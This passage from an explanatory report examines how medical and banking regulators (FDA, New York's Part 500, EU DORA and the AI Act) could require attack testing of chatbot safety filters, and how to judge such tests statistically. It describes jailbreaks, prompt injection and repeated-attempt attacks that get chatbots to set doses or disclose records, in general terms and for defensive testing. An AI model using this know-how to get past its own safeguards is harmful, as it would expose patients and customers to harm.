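The agency recommends four types of test. In the first two, the maker shows that it has met each security requirement and that its protections work against the threats it has identified. In the third, it looks for weaknesses with methods that include misuse cases, malformed or unexpected inputs, and fuzz testing, in which a program sends large numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. The fourth is a penetration test, and the report on it should state the testers' independence and technical expertise,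 the scope, the duration, the methods and the findings. If an outside firm did the work, the maker should submit that firm's original report and explain why it left any problem unfixed. Testing should continue after release at intervals that suit the risk, for example once a year.

In ordinary software testing, a maker may reasonably leave a defect alone if it is unlikely to matter. The FDA warns in the guidance that the same defect may need fixing in security testing, because someone could exploit it and do greater harm. A filter that only rarely lets the chatbot give a forbidden dose has a defect of this kind.

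The FDA also applies its security objectives to devices that contain AI, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, from the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a dramatic increase in the agency's security questions about AI devices. It advises makers to submit the results of fuzz and penetration tests along with threat models that address AI.

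CR515, an industry report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), lists 15 types of threat to devices that use machine learning. Arnett writes that the FDA's recognition of it took effect on February 19, 2026, and AAMI (2026) describes it as filling gaps in existing industry guidance. One of the threats is adversarial evasion, which Hogan Lovells summarises as crafted inputs that cause misclassifications while the device is running. A jailbreak that gets past an input classifier fits that description. A maker that follows CR515 would therefore have difficulty explaining why its threat model left out attacks on the filter. However, a threat model only identifies what to test and doesn't specify how rigorous the tests should be.

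Some jailbreaks may not count as cybersecurity problems. A prompt injection that extracts another patient's record breaches confidentiality, which is one of the FDA's security objectives. But if a patient talks the chatbot into setting a dose for himself, a maker could argue that this is a clinical safety problem, because the patient hasn't broken into anything. The guidance includes misuse cases, which weakens that argument, and element S.2 of the FDA's discussion paper would cover both kinds of attack. Today, however, a maker could still submit a thorough penetration test of its servers in which nobody tried to jailbreak the chatbot.

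The guidance isn't binding, and the FDA states that "should" means a recommendation. A maker can use another approach that satisfies the law. This isn't easy for a cyber device, because the maker must convince the FDA that the alternative provides reasonable assurance of security.

### Financial firms in New York

New York's cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, is binding on anyone who operates under a licence, charter or similar authorisation under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws. This includes many banks and insurers, but generally not banks with only a federal charter. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) requires these firms to have qualified employees or contractors carry out penetration tests at least once a year, from both inside and outside the firms' systems. Firms with fewer than 20 staff, less than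 $7.5 million in annual revenue or less than $15 million in assets, counting affiliates, are exempt from this requirement.

The original 2017 regulation let a firm rely on effective continuous monitoring instead of annual tests. The amendment removed that option, and the new duty applied from April 29, 2024, according to Debevoise's *A Summary of the Final Amendments to the NYDFS Cyber Rules* (2023). The change is a useful precedent for filters because a vendor may well offer to monitor live conversations instead of undergoing an attack test.

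Each April, the chief executive and the head of information security sign a statement that the firm materially complied during the previous year, or that it did not. Firms don't routinely send their test reports to the state, but they must keep the supporting records for five years. The department can demand those records at any time, so a false statement is risky even if nobody asks for the report that year.

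Part 500's definitions fit the bank's assistant well, although the regulation doesn't name safety filters. It defines penetration testing as trying to "circumvent or defeat the security features of an information system", and a filter that stops the assistant from revealing balances is easily described as a security feature. Its definition of a cybersecurity event includes attempts to misuse a system as well as attempts to enter it without permission, so someone who jailbreaks the assistant into helping with fraud has arguably caused a cybersecurity event.

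The department hasn't adopted this reading explicitly. Its October 2024 letter on how firms should use Part 500 to deal with AI-related risks added no requirements (Mayer Brown, 2024). The amendment also sets no minimum number of hours or attempts for a test, so a bank could include the assistant in its annual test, give the testers one afternoon with it and report no findings.

### Threat-led tests in the European Union

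The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has two levels of testing. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, all but the very smallest financial firms must test, at least once a year, every system that supports critical or important functions. The testers must be independent but may work for the firm, and firms can choose from several methods, including penetration testing. The Austrian financial supervisor (FMA) adds in *DORA* that firms should also test after larger changes, incidents or upgrades. That would matter for a filter, which a vendor may update every month.

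The second level is threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the criminals most likely to attack that particular firm. Authorities select the firms, which must do this at least every three years unless the authority changes the interval. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules, which cover systemically important banks, the largest payment firms and insurers, and central parts of the market such as clearing houses, unless the authority decides that a test isn't justified.

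A test starts with a small control team inside the firm. This team keeps the test secret from the staff who defend the systems. An outside intelligence provider studies who might attack and how, and the control team chooses at least three scenarios. The testers then attack the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks, working towards "flags", agreed objectives such as reaching a particular database. An external testing team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two or more testers with at least two years each.

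If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", meaning information or access that lets them continue. Suppose the flag in a test of the bank's assistant is a transfer to an account that the testers control, and the filter blocks every attempt to request it. The control team could switch off the filter for one test account and see whether the separate check on transfers stops the payment. The bank would then learn how hard its filter was to beat and how much would go wrong if somebody beat it.

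After the attack, the testers have four weeks to report the flags they reached and missed, the routes that worked and failed, and any leg-ups they received. The defenders write their own report, and both sides replay the attack together. The authority follows every phase and receives a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing them. It then issues an attestation that the firm carried out the test properly. The attestation lists the dates, the functions tested and the length of the attack, but it has no pass mark, so a bank can receive one even if the testers captured every flag.

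Vendors can't easily refuse to take part in these tests, because DORA requires their contracts to include full cooperation when they support a critical or important function. Banks that share a vendor may pool their testing under certain conditions. If the bank's assistant supports payments, the contract with its filter vendor might well need this cooperation clause. A US bank generally has to negotiate similar access itself.

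The table compares the four arrangements.

| Rule | Who tests | How often | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance (recommended) | Makers of devices with cybersecurity risks | Before submission, then at intervals that suit the risk | The FDA, including original outside reports |
| Part 500 | Firms with New York authorisation, except small ones | At least yearly | The firm, and the state on request |
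| DORA, general testing | Most EU financial firms | At least yearly for critical or important functions | Mainly the firm |
| DORA, threat-led testing | Large or central firms that authorities select | At least every three years, unless the authority changes it | The firm and the authority, which gets a summary and a plan for fixes |

An assistant could fall outside the threat-led test even at a large bank. The test covers critical or important functions, and a bank might not put a chatbot that only explains card fees in that group. The intelligence provider might also conclude that criminals would rather phone customers than attack the chatbot. Even if the test includes the assistant, the vendor could replace the filter dozens of times in the three years before the next test.

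### The EU AI Act

Unlike DORA and Part 500, which cover information systems in general, Article 15 of the EU AI Act deals specifically with AI. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must include measures against threats such as tampered training data and inputs designed to make a model err.

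Article 15 comes closer than the other rules to a legal duty of adversarial robustness, but the duty concerns design. The article doesn't specify an attack test, an attack budget or an acceptable success rate. It is also unclear whether "unauthorised third parties" includes a patient who is allowed to use the chatbot and jailbreaks it.

The duty does not apply yet. Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III). An amending regulation postponed the duties for that list by 16 months, to December 2, 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices, the duties apply from August 2028. The EU Council gave the changes final approval in June (EUbusiness, 2026, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*).

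The bank's assistant can move money, but it probably isn't high-risk as long as it doesn't assess anyone's creditworthiness, so Article 15 may never apply to it. The hospital's chatbot is more likely to be high-risk, either as a medical device or because Annex III also includes emergency patient triage. If it qualifies because of triage, the earlier date might apply.

Elsewhere, the Act explicitly requires adversarial testing. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to conduct and document it to find systemic risks. The duty falls on the model developer and concerns large-scale risks, so a developer could meet it in full without trying to make the model break a hospital's rule on doses.

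### How far the comparison with penetration testing holds

Suppose a tester finds that the hospital's portal is missing a permission check, which lets one patient open another's records. The attack works every time. A developer fixes the code, the tester tries again, and the attempt fails. Everyone can reasonably consider the problem solved.

Suppose the tester finds a jailbreak that makes the chatbot set a dose in 6 of 20 attempts. The vendor retrains the filter, and the tester's next attempt fails. That is weak evidence of a fix, because a jailbreak that still worked 30% of the time would fail a single attempt 70% of the time. Twenty failures in a row would be much more convincing, because if nothing had changed and the attempts were independent, that would happen in less than one in a thousand retests (0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008). Even then, a reworded version of the jailbreak might still succeed,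 and there is no faulty line of code that the vendor could correct to rule that out.

This contrast is easy to exaggerate, because ordinary programs can also receive a practically unlimited range of inputs, and some of their bugs appear only occasionally. Regulators accept penetration test results, even though no test proves that a system has no flaws left, because the tests find problems worth fixing and show roughly how hard the testers had to work. An attack test of a filter can provide the same information.

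Much of a chatbot is ordinary software. If messages from an old version of the bank's mobile app bypass the filter, or the assistant can pay a new payee without the customer's confirmation, a conventional penetration test should catch the flaw and a developer can fix it permanently. These may be the most valuable findings, because such flaws can let an attack succeed every time. The conventional report is a poor fit mainly for the part of the system that classifies language.

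| Part of a penetration test report | Use for a safety filter |
|---|---|
| Testers' independence | Keep |
| Testers' expertise | Keep, but add experience with language models |
| Scope | Keep, but add the versions and settings of the filter, the model and the system prompt |
| Methods | Keep, but state what the testers could see and whether they adapted |
| Duration | Replace with a full attack budget |
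| List of findings | Keep for ordinary software flaws; add success rates and severity for the filter |
| Retest after a fix | Replace one attempt with many, including new variants |
| False-block rate | Add, since the standard report has no equivalent |

Testers' expertise needs attention because the EU's list of skills for threat-led testers includes social engineering, exploit development and physical break-ins, but not attacks on language models. A team could meet every requirement without ever having jailbroken a chatbot. The hospital's team would also need someone who can tell a dangerous dose from a harmless repetition of the instructions on the packet. Penetration testers rarely need help deciding whether an attack worked, because they can check whether they obtained the database. Attacks involving the bank's balances and transfers are similarly easy to check because they leave clear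 records, but for most forbidden advice somebody has to grade the answer.

Duration is a reasonable measure of effort when people do the work by hand, but a much less useful one when a program can make thousands of attempts overnight. Two reports could both list a duration of five days, one for a person who typed 200 messages and the other for an automated attacker that sent 200,000. A regulator who read only the standard headings would not know which filter had faced the harder test.

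A list of findings has a similar problem because it omits the number of attempts. "Three serious jailbreaks found" could describe a strong filter after 50,000 attempts or a weak one after 50. The EU's rules for threat-led tests partly solve this by requiring testers to report the routes that failed as well as those that succeeded. But one route may involve a single attempt or a thousand, so a filter report also needs to give the number of attempts.

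A standard report doesn't include the false-block rate because a good software patch seldom blocks legitimate users. Retraining a filter often does block them, so the testers should measure the rate again at every retest.

Because threat-led tests are secret, they could improve on the usual laboratory test of a filter. In a laboratory, the attacker can generally keep trying, whereas a bank may lock an account after several refused requests, or its staff may notice them. If an attack works 2% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker has about an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts but only about 10% in five. A covert test on the live service would show how many attempts the bank allows in practice. A low number would be less reassuring if criminals could easily open or steal more accounts, so the testers would need to try that too.

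Live testing is harder to justify at a hospital. A tester who poses as a suicidal patient may take a nurse away from a real patient, and a successful attack could expose real records. The hospital could run most attempts on a copy of the system with invented patients, and only a few on the live system, where staff can stop them immediately. The copy would have to use the same filter settings and model version as the live service for the results to apply to it.

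## Where do the medical and banking frameworks fall short against attackers?

Device regulation and bank model risk management developed mainly to catch unintentional errors, such as an X-ray program that misreads images from old machines or a credit model that fails in a recession. The table compares how they would treat a chatbot's safety filter. The medical column assumes the chatbot is a device and the FDA requires a submission, which is uncertain for the hospital's symptom chatbot. The banking column follows SR 26-2.

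| | Medical devices (FDA) | Bank model risk management |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Mainly the manufacturer | The bank that uses the model, even if a vendor built it |
| What is reviewed? | The finished device, including its filter, but mostly its medical functions | Each "model"; generative AI and fixed rules fall outside |
| When? | Before sale, and again after significant changes | Usually before first use, then as often as the bank thinks the model needs it |
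| With what data? | Cases that represent the intended patients | Business data that developers held back, and real-world outcomes |
| By whom? | The maker tests and FDA staff review | Independent staff or outsiders validate, and examiners may review later |
| With what legal force? | A binding statute, with most details about testing in non-binding guidance | Guidance; a bank faces no criticism merely for departing from it |
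| Whose harm counts? | Chiefly patients' | Chiefly the bank's, in financial terms |

The FDA can keep a product off the market but has little control over how a hospital configures it. Bank examiners deal directly with the firm that runs the chatbot, but they have no specific rule on attack tests to enforce. Both the medical and banking frameworks also suffer from unrepresentative test data and missing records.

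### Ordinary messages make poor attack tests

SR 26-2's examples of model testing include out-of-sample tests, which use records the developer held back from training, and out-of-time tests, which use records from a later period. Both are good tests of a credit model, but for the bank's assistant they would consist almost entirely of messages from ordinary customers asking about card fees and late payments, so they would include few attacks.

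A filter's failure rate in ordinary use is an average, weighted by how often people send each message:

ordinary failure rate = sum over all messages of (share of traffic × chance that the filter fails)

An attacker needs only one message that reliably works, however rare it is among ordinary messages. Suppose one odd phrasing makes the hospital's chatbot set a dose nine times out of ten, and one patient message in 100,000 uses it. The phrasing adds only 0.0009 percentage points to the ordinary failure rate. A validation set of 5,000 real messages has about a 95% chance of missing it, and even a set of 50,000 has a 61% chance. Collecting more real messages is therefore a slow way to find the weakness, and a validator who did find it would probably call it negligible.

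Attackers also react to the filter, whereas a recession doesn't react to a bank's credit model. Banks have seen this behavior in fraud detection, where criminals change their methods once a model starts to catch them. A validator with that background should readily accept that last year's attack results may not hold this year.

The FDA's preference for acceptance criteria set in advance would help. Before testing, the maker could write down the forbidden results, the attack budget and the highest attack success rate it will accept, so that testers couldn't stop as soon as the numbers looked good. Banks could build on effective challenge by having the independent reviewer attack the assistant, or hire someone who can, instead of only reading the developers' test report. SR 11-7 offered a more direct basis for such attacks because it recommended tests with extreme inputs, which SR 26-2's examples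 don't include.

### Many successful attacks leave no record

Outcomes analysis works only if the bank learns the outcome, and when a filter fails, the bank often doesn't find out. A customer whose money disappears will usually complain, but if the assistant discloses her balance to a stranger, the only trace may be a transcript that looks like a routine enquiry. If a patient falls ill after talking the hospital's chatbot into setting a dose, the doctor who treats him may never hear about the chatbot.

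Incident counts can mislead because banks notice only some successful attacks. Suppose attackers get past a bank's filter 40 times in a month and the bank notices 5% of these attacks, so it records two. It then improves both its filter and its monitoring. The next month, attackers succeed 20 times and the bank notices 20% of the attacks, so it records four. Recorded incidents have doubled even though successful attacks have halved. A supervisor who ranked banks by reported incidents would favour those with weak monitoring.

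The FDA faces the same difficulty after a device goes on sale. In September 2025 it asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI devices, including those with generative AI, perform in real use (Malek, *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Better measures of average performance would help detect many faults but would probably miss attacks, which are too rare to noticeably change an average.

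Attack tests avoid this problem because the testers know whether they obtained the balance. A bank could reasonably count these tests as outcomes analysis under SR 26-2, since the Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept many forms of it, including testing during a model's development.

The bank can also test its monitoring by adding staged transcripts of successful attacks to those its reviewers read. Suppose it adds 50 and the reviewers spot ten. If they also found four real attacks that month, the true number was perhaps 20, assuming real attacks are as easy to spot as staged ones. A careful fraudster's attacks are probably harder to spot, so 20 is more likely to be too low than too high. A device maker could run the same test as part of postmarket monitoring.

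### A filter can fall between categories

The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, points out that AI can be treated as a model, as software or as a third-party service. It warns supervisors against assuming that AI is close enough to any of these to fit the existing framework, because misclassifying AI creates blind spots that can grow over time.

A filter on a bank's assistant may be a model, a security control and a vendor's product all at once. The model risk team validates the classifier and reports its miss rate. The security team checks that nobody can send messages around it. The vendor management team reads the supplier's contract and certificates. Each team can do its job well without anyone asking whether a fraudster can get a customer's balance out of the complete assistant. If the developer of the foundation model then weakens the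 model's refusals, more attacks will succeed, even though the components the first two teams examined haven't changed.

The hospital has a similar problem with its suppliers, because some of a device's protection can come from a company that doesn't make the device. Hall Render notes that a third-party foundation model may influence a device's refusals, content policies and version control, while the device maker may have little information about the model. The FDA is considering a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File", through which the model developer would give the agency confidential information to use when reviewing devices. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently.

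That division of responsibility seems right, because the maker won't necessarily learn from a confidential file at the FDA that the model's refusals changed last week. Arnold & Porter reports that the agency is also asking how makers should detect and evaluate such changes. Responsibility may be unclear among regulators too. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties and foresee confusion between regulators.

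Banking supervisors could borrow the FDA's practice of evaluating the finished product. SR 26-2's passage on aggregate risk already contains part of this idea. Under the same guidance, validating vendor products is important even when the vendor keeps the code, data or methods secret, and outside parties can do the work. Attack tests suit this situation well because testers can attack an assistant through its chat window without seeing any code. But SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, so applying these principles to the whole assistant would be voluntary for a bank.

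### The duty may miss the deployer or lack force

Suppose the hospital finds that its filter blocks too many messages from worried parents. It uses a vendor-supplied setting to raise the blocking threshold from 0.6 to 0.9, so that the filter blocks only the messages it scores as most dangerous. The maker ran its attack test at 0.6, so the FDA may have a sound report on a configuration that no patient uses.

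Device law requires some things of hospitals, such as reporting deaths that a device may have caused, but the manufacturer is responsible for validating the product. A hospital that rebuilt the chatbot might become a manufacturer itself, though one that changed a setting designed to be adjusted probably would not. The maker could reduce the gap by stating in its instructions which settings it tested and by giving hospitals a way to repeat the test after a change. Someone would still have to make sure that hospitals repeated it.

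Banks have the opposite problem. Examiners can ask the deployer about any setting, but the rule that the OCC and the FDIC finalised in August 2026 limits when they can formally demand a correction. Much of the debate has been about the requirement of material financial harm. For a chatbot, it may be just as hard to show that the bank departed from "generally accepted standards of prudent operation", which examiners must do unless the bank has broken a law.

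Commenters asked the agencies to list those standards, and some specifically wanted clarity about emerging risks. The agencies declined and left the matter to examiners' judgement, according to the rule's preamble in the Federal Register (2026). They also agreed that a bank can operate prudently without adopting best practices, including those examiners identify by comparing the bank with its peers.

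There is hardly a generally accepted standard for attack tests on chatbots that a bank could depart from. A bank criticized for running only a public benchmark could reply that its competitors do the same. The agencies reserve the right to find a widespread practice imprudent, but an examiner would need strong evidence to make that finding about something most of the industry does.

An examiner who can't meet the standard can still make a "supervisory observation". According to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the bank decides what to do about it, and the board isn't expected to see it. By contrast, the agencies may require a bank to correct a violation of law, even one too small for a formal notice. Even a one-sentence legal duty to run an attack test would therefore strengthen an examiner's position more than long guidance on how to run one.

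### The harm may fall on someone else

A calculation with invented figures shows why SR 26-2's financial definition of model risk can matter. An attack test costs a bank $60,000 and would prevent an attack that exposes the balances and addresses of 400 customers. The bank expects the attack to cost it $50 per customer in letters and credit monitoring, or $20,000 in total. If the bank counts only its own losses, the test isn't worth buying, even when the attack is certain to happen without it. Some of the customers whose data would be exposed would surely want the bank to run the test anyway.

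Several commenters on the August rule objected that it disregarded operational risks and risks to consumers. Others warned that if examiners could call a practice unsafe or unsound only when material harm was "likely", they would be unable to address unlikely but severe events. The agencies kept the word, saying it struck the right balance between probability, clarity and simplicity, though they apply a lower threshold of financial harm to banks with riskier activities or more complex operations.

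A bank can lose money if customers sue over harm the assistant caused. According to an opinion article in American Banker, since January 2026 insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. A bank could therefore have to pay most of a large claim itself, which gives it a financial reason to test. The incentive is weaker for harms that customers never discover or can't trace to the assistant.

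The medical framework does better because it focuses on injury to patients. But the grid in the FDA's discussion paper rates the harm from relying on a *wrong* output. If a man tricks a hospital's chatbot into showing him his neighbour's record, the output does harm because it is correct. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance covers this kind of disclosure for devices, so a maker should combine its rating with the grid's.

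For banks, the OCC's framework for examiners offers a way to widen the definition, because it includes the effect on customers when classifying risk. The OCC (2026) also treats AI as something that can add to existing kinds of risk, including compliance risk, which covers many harms to customers. A bank could record the worst plausible harm to a customer next to its own expected loss and base the amount of testing on whichever is more serious.

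### Are existing principles enough?

Many people with experience of supervision would say that these gaps don't call for new rules. Harker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, takes this view. The idea of effective challenge doesn't exclude attackers. An examiner can ask any bank who tried to break its assistant, what they obtained and what the bank changed afterwards. She will learn a good deal from a poor answer, whether or not a rule required the test.

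Examiners do ask such questions. Tolomia reports that in routine examinations they are extending the tools they already use for models, outside vendors and consumer protection to cover AI. They look especially at whether AI tools use information they weren't authorised to access, which is close to what a tester would check on the bank's assistant. The guidance's lack of legal force may also matter less than it seems. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks typically comply closely with guidance of this kind.

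Detailed rules also have a serious disadvantage, because attacks change faster than regulators can write. If a regulator had prescribed a public list of attack prompts in early 2025, vendors could have trained their filters on it. Those filters might then have passed the test but missed new attacks. In Young's results, the filter with the best overall score caught far fewer harmful prompts when they were new. Firms would have spent money on a test and learned little from it, and could have cited their compliance when something went wrong. The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and expects to update it regularly. In May 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that supervisors of new technology need to keep refining their approach, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Prepares New Playbook to Support Bank AI Adoption*.

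Even up-to-date rules have drawbacks. One commenter on the August rule complained that bank employees spend more and more time complying with examiners' mandates. If a small bank has to document every setting of a chatbot for card-fee questions, it may not offer one, and its customers will have to wait on the phone.

The objection that detailed rules become outdated is convincing for rules that list specific attacks or set a passing score on a fixed test. It is much weaker for a rule that requires an attack test and a record of the threat model, the attack budget and the results. New York's cybersecurity regulation requires yearly penetration tests but doesn't list the attacks testers must try, so new techniques don't make it obsolete. A requirement to report the number of attempts should become outdated just as slowly.

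Existing principles deal best with the problem of test data. A skilled examiner can use the principle of effective challenge to ask for adaptive tests, and she will adjust to new attacks sooner than a regulation would. But banks' answers are still hard to compare without a stated attack budget.

The frameworks can also deal with much of the problem of missing records. SR 26-2's description of outcomes analysis is already broad enough to include attack tests and staged attacks. But an examiner has to know to ask for them, because a bank with no recorded incidents will look safe.

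Bank examiners have more freedom than the FDA to look beyond formal categories. An examiner at a national bank can use the OCC's framework to review the whole assistant, regardless of how its parts are classified under SR 26-2. The FDA is bound by Congress's definition of a medical device. If the hospital's chatbot falls outside that definition, FDA reviewers have no discretion to review its filter.

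The argument is weakest on the deployer's duty, which depends on examiners who regularly visit the firm. The FDA has no such examiners to routinely ask a hospital why it raised its blocking threshold. Banks may continue to follow guidance closely, but much of their compliance probably came from expecting examiners to criticise them if they fell short. SR 26-2 and the August rule have weakened that expectation, so banks' past behaviour is an uncertain guide.

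Existing principles only partly cover harm to people outside the bank. Examiners can act on a breach of privacy or consumer law, but they may have no rule to cite for bad advice that costs the bank nothing. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to step in on agentic AI, which the federal banking agencies have left out of their guidance.

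## How much testing is enough for a result to mean something?

Suppose a bank tells an examiner that testers attacked its customer assistant 300 times and never succeeded. Even if one attack in 200 succeeds on average, all 300 attempts would fail about 22% of the time (0.995³⁰⁰). The strength of this evidence depends on the number of attempts, how similar they were, how accurate the grader was, and how long a real attacker would keep trying.

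### When no attack succeeds

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, testers can rule out any p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The borderline value is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. Drug researchers call this the rule of three. By this rule, 300 attempts without a filter failure support a claim that p is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%.

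Kaur (2026), who works at a security vendor's research lab, calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a model must pass 299 prompts without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails on fewer than one in 100, and 2,995 to show that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000. Kaur argues that public benchmarks are large enough to detect common failures but far too small to detect rare ones. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used benchmark.

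If one attack succeeds, the bank would need 473 attempts, instead of 299, to support a claim of "below 1%". It should set the number of attempts before testing begins.

When some attacks succeed, the measured success rate needs a range. In the hospital's invented test, 12 of 200 attempts succeeded, which is consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 10%. Young's 145 new prompts leave a margin of about 8 percentage points either way. The textbook formula for these margins, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), fails badly on small tests. If no attempts succeed, it gives a margin of zero, however few attempts the testers made. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

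Showing that a filter has improved takes more data than showing that it is fairly good. According to Kaur, if the hospital retrains its filter to halve a 1% attack success rate, it needs about 3,700 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many vendors' claims of improvement probably rest on far fewer attempts.

These bounds apply only to the mix of attacks in the test. A clean result on typed jailbreaks sets no limit on how often instructions hidden in an uploaded document would work. Kaur found that the prompts in two public benchmarks resemble one another more than three times as closely as they resemble real users' messages. Those users' messages were ordinary ones, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks. Nobody seems to have published a large enough collection of real attacks to check.

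### An attacker who keeps trying

The bounds above apply to a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. The table combines this calculation with the rule of three to give, at the 95% confidence level, the highest chance of success consistent with a test in which no attempt succeeded.

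| Clean attempts in the test | Attacker makes 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 3,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To keep an attacker's chance of success below 5%, testers need about 58 clean attempts for every attempt the attacker can make, or about 5,840 for an attacker with 100 tries. If the bank locks an account after five refused requests, and fraudsters can't easily get more accounts, about 290 are enough. Limiting attempts may therefore require much less testing than proving that the filter can withstand an unlimited number.

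These figures assume that every forbidden request is equally hard to obtain, which is rarely true. Suppose 100 forbidden requests have an average success rate of 1%. If each request succeeds 1% of the time, 100 attempts at each would obtain about 63 of them. If one request always succeeds and the others never do, 100 attempts at each would obtain only that one. Testers can't distinguish these cases by trying each request once. The bank could fix a single weak request, but it would have to strengthen the whole filter if every request sometimes succeeded.

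Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this variation between requests to predict the results of long attacks from short ones. They make n attempts at each request, and estimate from the results how widely the success probability varies. The share of requests that would give way within a larger number of attempts, N, is then roughly

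share(N) = 1 − (1 − share(n)) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α comes from the estimated variation. With a lower α, the remaining requests succeed more slowly. If 60% of requests succeeded within 100 attempts and α were 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts would be 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 84%.

Feng and colleagues tried this on 159 harmful requests with three kinds of attack and two models. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as exact, was off by 12.04 points on average. It does worse because it treats a request that failed in all 100 attempts as one that will never succeed. In one case the true rate was 93%, and the simpler method predicted 77% while Feng and colleagues' method predicted 89%.

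The method may not work as well in other settings. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that the pattern of variation the method assumes fitted another attack poorly. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success over many attempts follows no single fixed power law and that small sets of prompts distort the fit. A bank that relies on such a forecast should check it with longer runs on at least some of its requests.

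Deployment also increases the number of different requests. A hospital may test 1,000 questions and then receive 100,000, one of which may be worse than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test request is to produce a forbidden answer, including requests that didn't produce one in the test. They then take the ten highest probabilities, fit a straight line to them on a suitable logarithmic scale, and extend the line to the larger number of requests.

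When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is accurate enough to warn a hospital of a problem but too rough to show compliance with a precise limit. Across their tests of the single riskiest request, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time.

The forecasts also assume that later requests come from the same source as the test requests and that attackers don't adapt. They may therefore work better for the hospital's ordinary traffic than for a fraudster who studies the bank's replies. Most of the experiments read the probabilities directly from the model, but a firm that rents a model often can't do this. The alternative was more expensive, because it meant generating at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests.

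### Similar prompts count for less

Testers often reach a large number of prompts by writing many variants of a few attacks. If a filter stops one variant, it will probably stop most of the others, so each extra variant adds less information than a new attack would. Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) attributes to the statistician Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

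Here m is the number of variants of each attack and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 0, the variants are as informative as unrelated prompts, and if it is 1, all the variants of an attack give the same result and together count as one prompt. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect.

Suppose a test uses 150 types of attack with 20 variants of each, for a total of 3,000 prompts. If ρ, the correlation between results for variants of the same attack, is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, and the 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 450 independent ones. If the filter has no failures, the test then supports an upper bound of roughly 0.7% on the failure rate, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent prompts would support. The 0.7% is approximate because the design effect describes how much an average varies.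 When a precise bound matters, Kaur recommends a model that includes the correlation directly.

| Types of attack | Variants of each | Prompts | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 20 | 3,000 | 448 |
| 150 | 100 | 15,000 | 489 |
| 750 | 4 | 3,000 | 1,579 |

Using five times as many variants barely increases the effective size, which cannot exceed 500 (150 ÷ 0.3) however many variants are added. Using five times as many types, with the same total number of prompts, more than triples it. A deployer should therefore pay for new types of attack before more variants. An examiner should ask how many types a test contained as well as how many prompts.

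The correlation ρ can be hard to estimate. If no attack succeeds, every result is the same, so the test gives no information about ρ. The testers would have to use a value from an earlier round in which some attacks succeeded, or assume a cautiously high one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust the margin of error for related questions without a separate estimate of ρ. But these tend to be too small when there are few groups, and *GYROval* cites a conventional minimum of about 50 groups.

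Repeated answers to the same prompt also form a cluster. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reported harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers generated five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but the card omitted the number of harmful ones. A reader can therefore estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce a harmful answer, but not the share of answers that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

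### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

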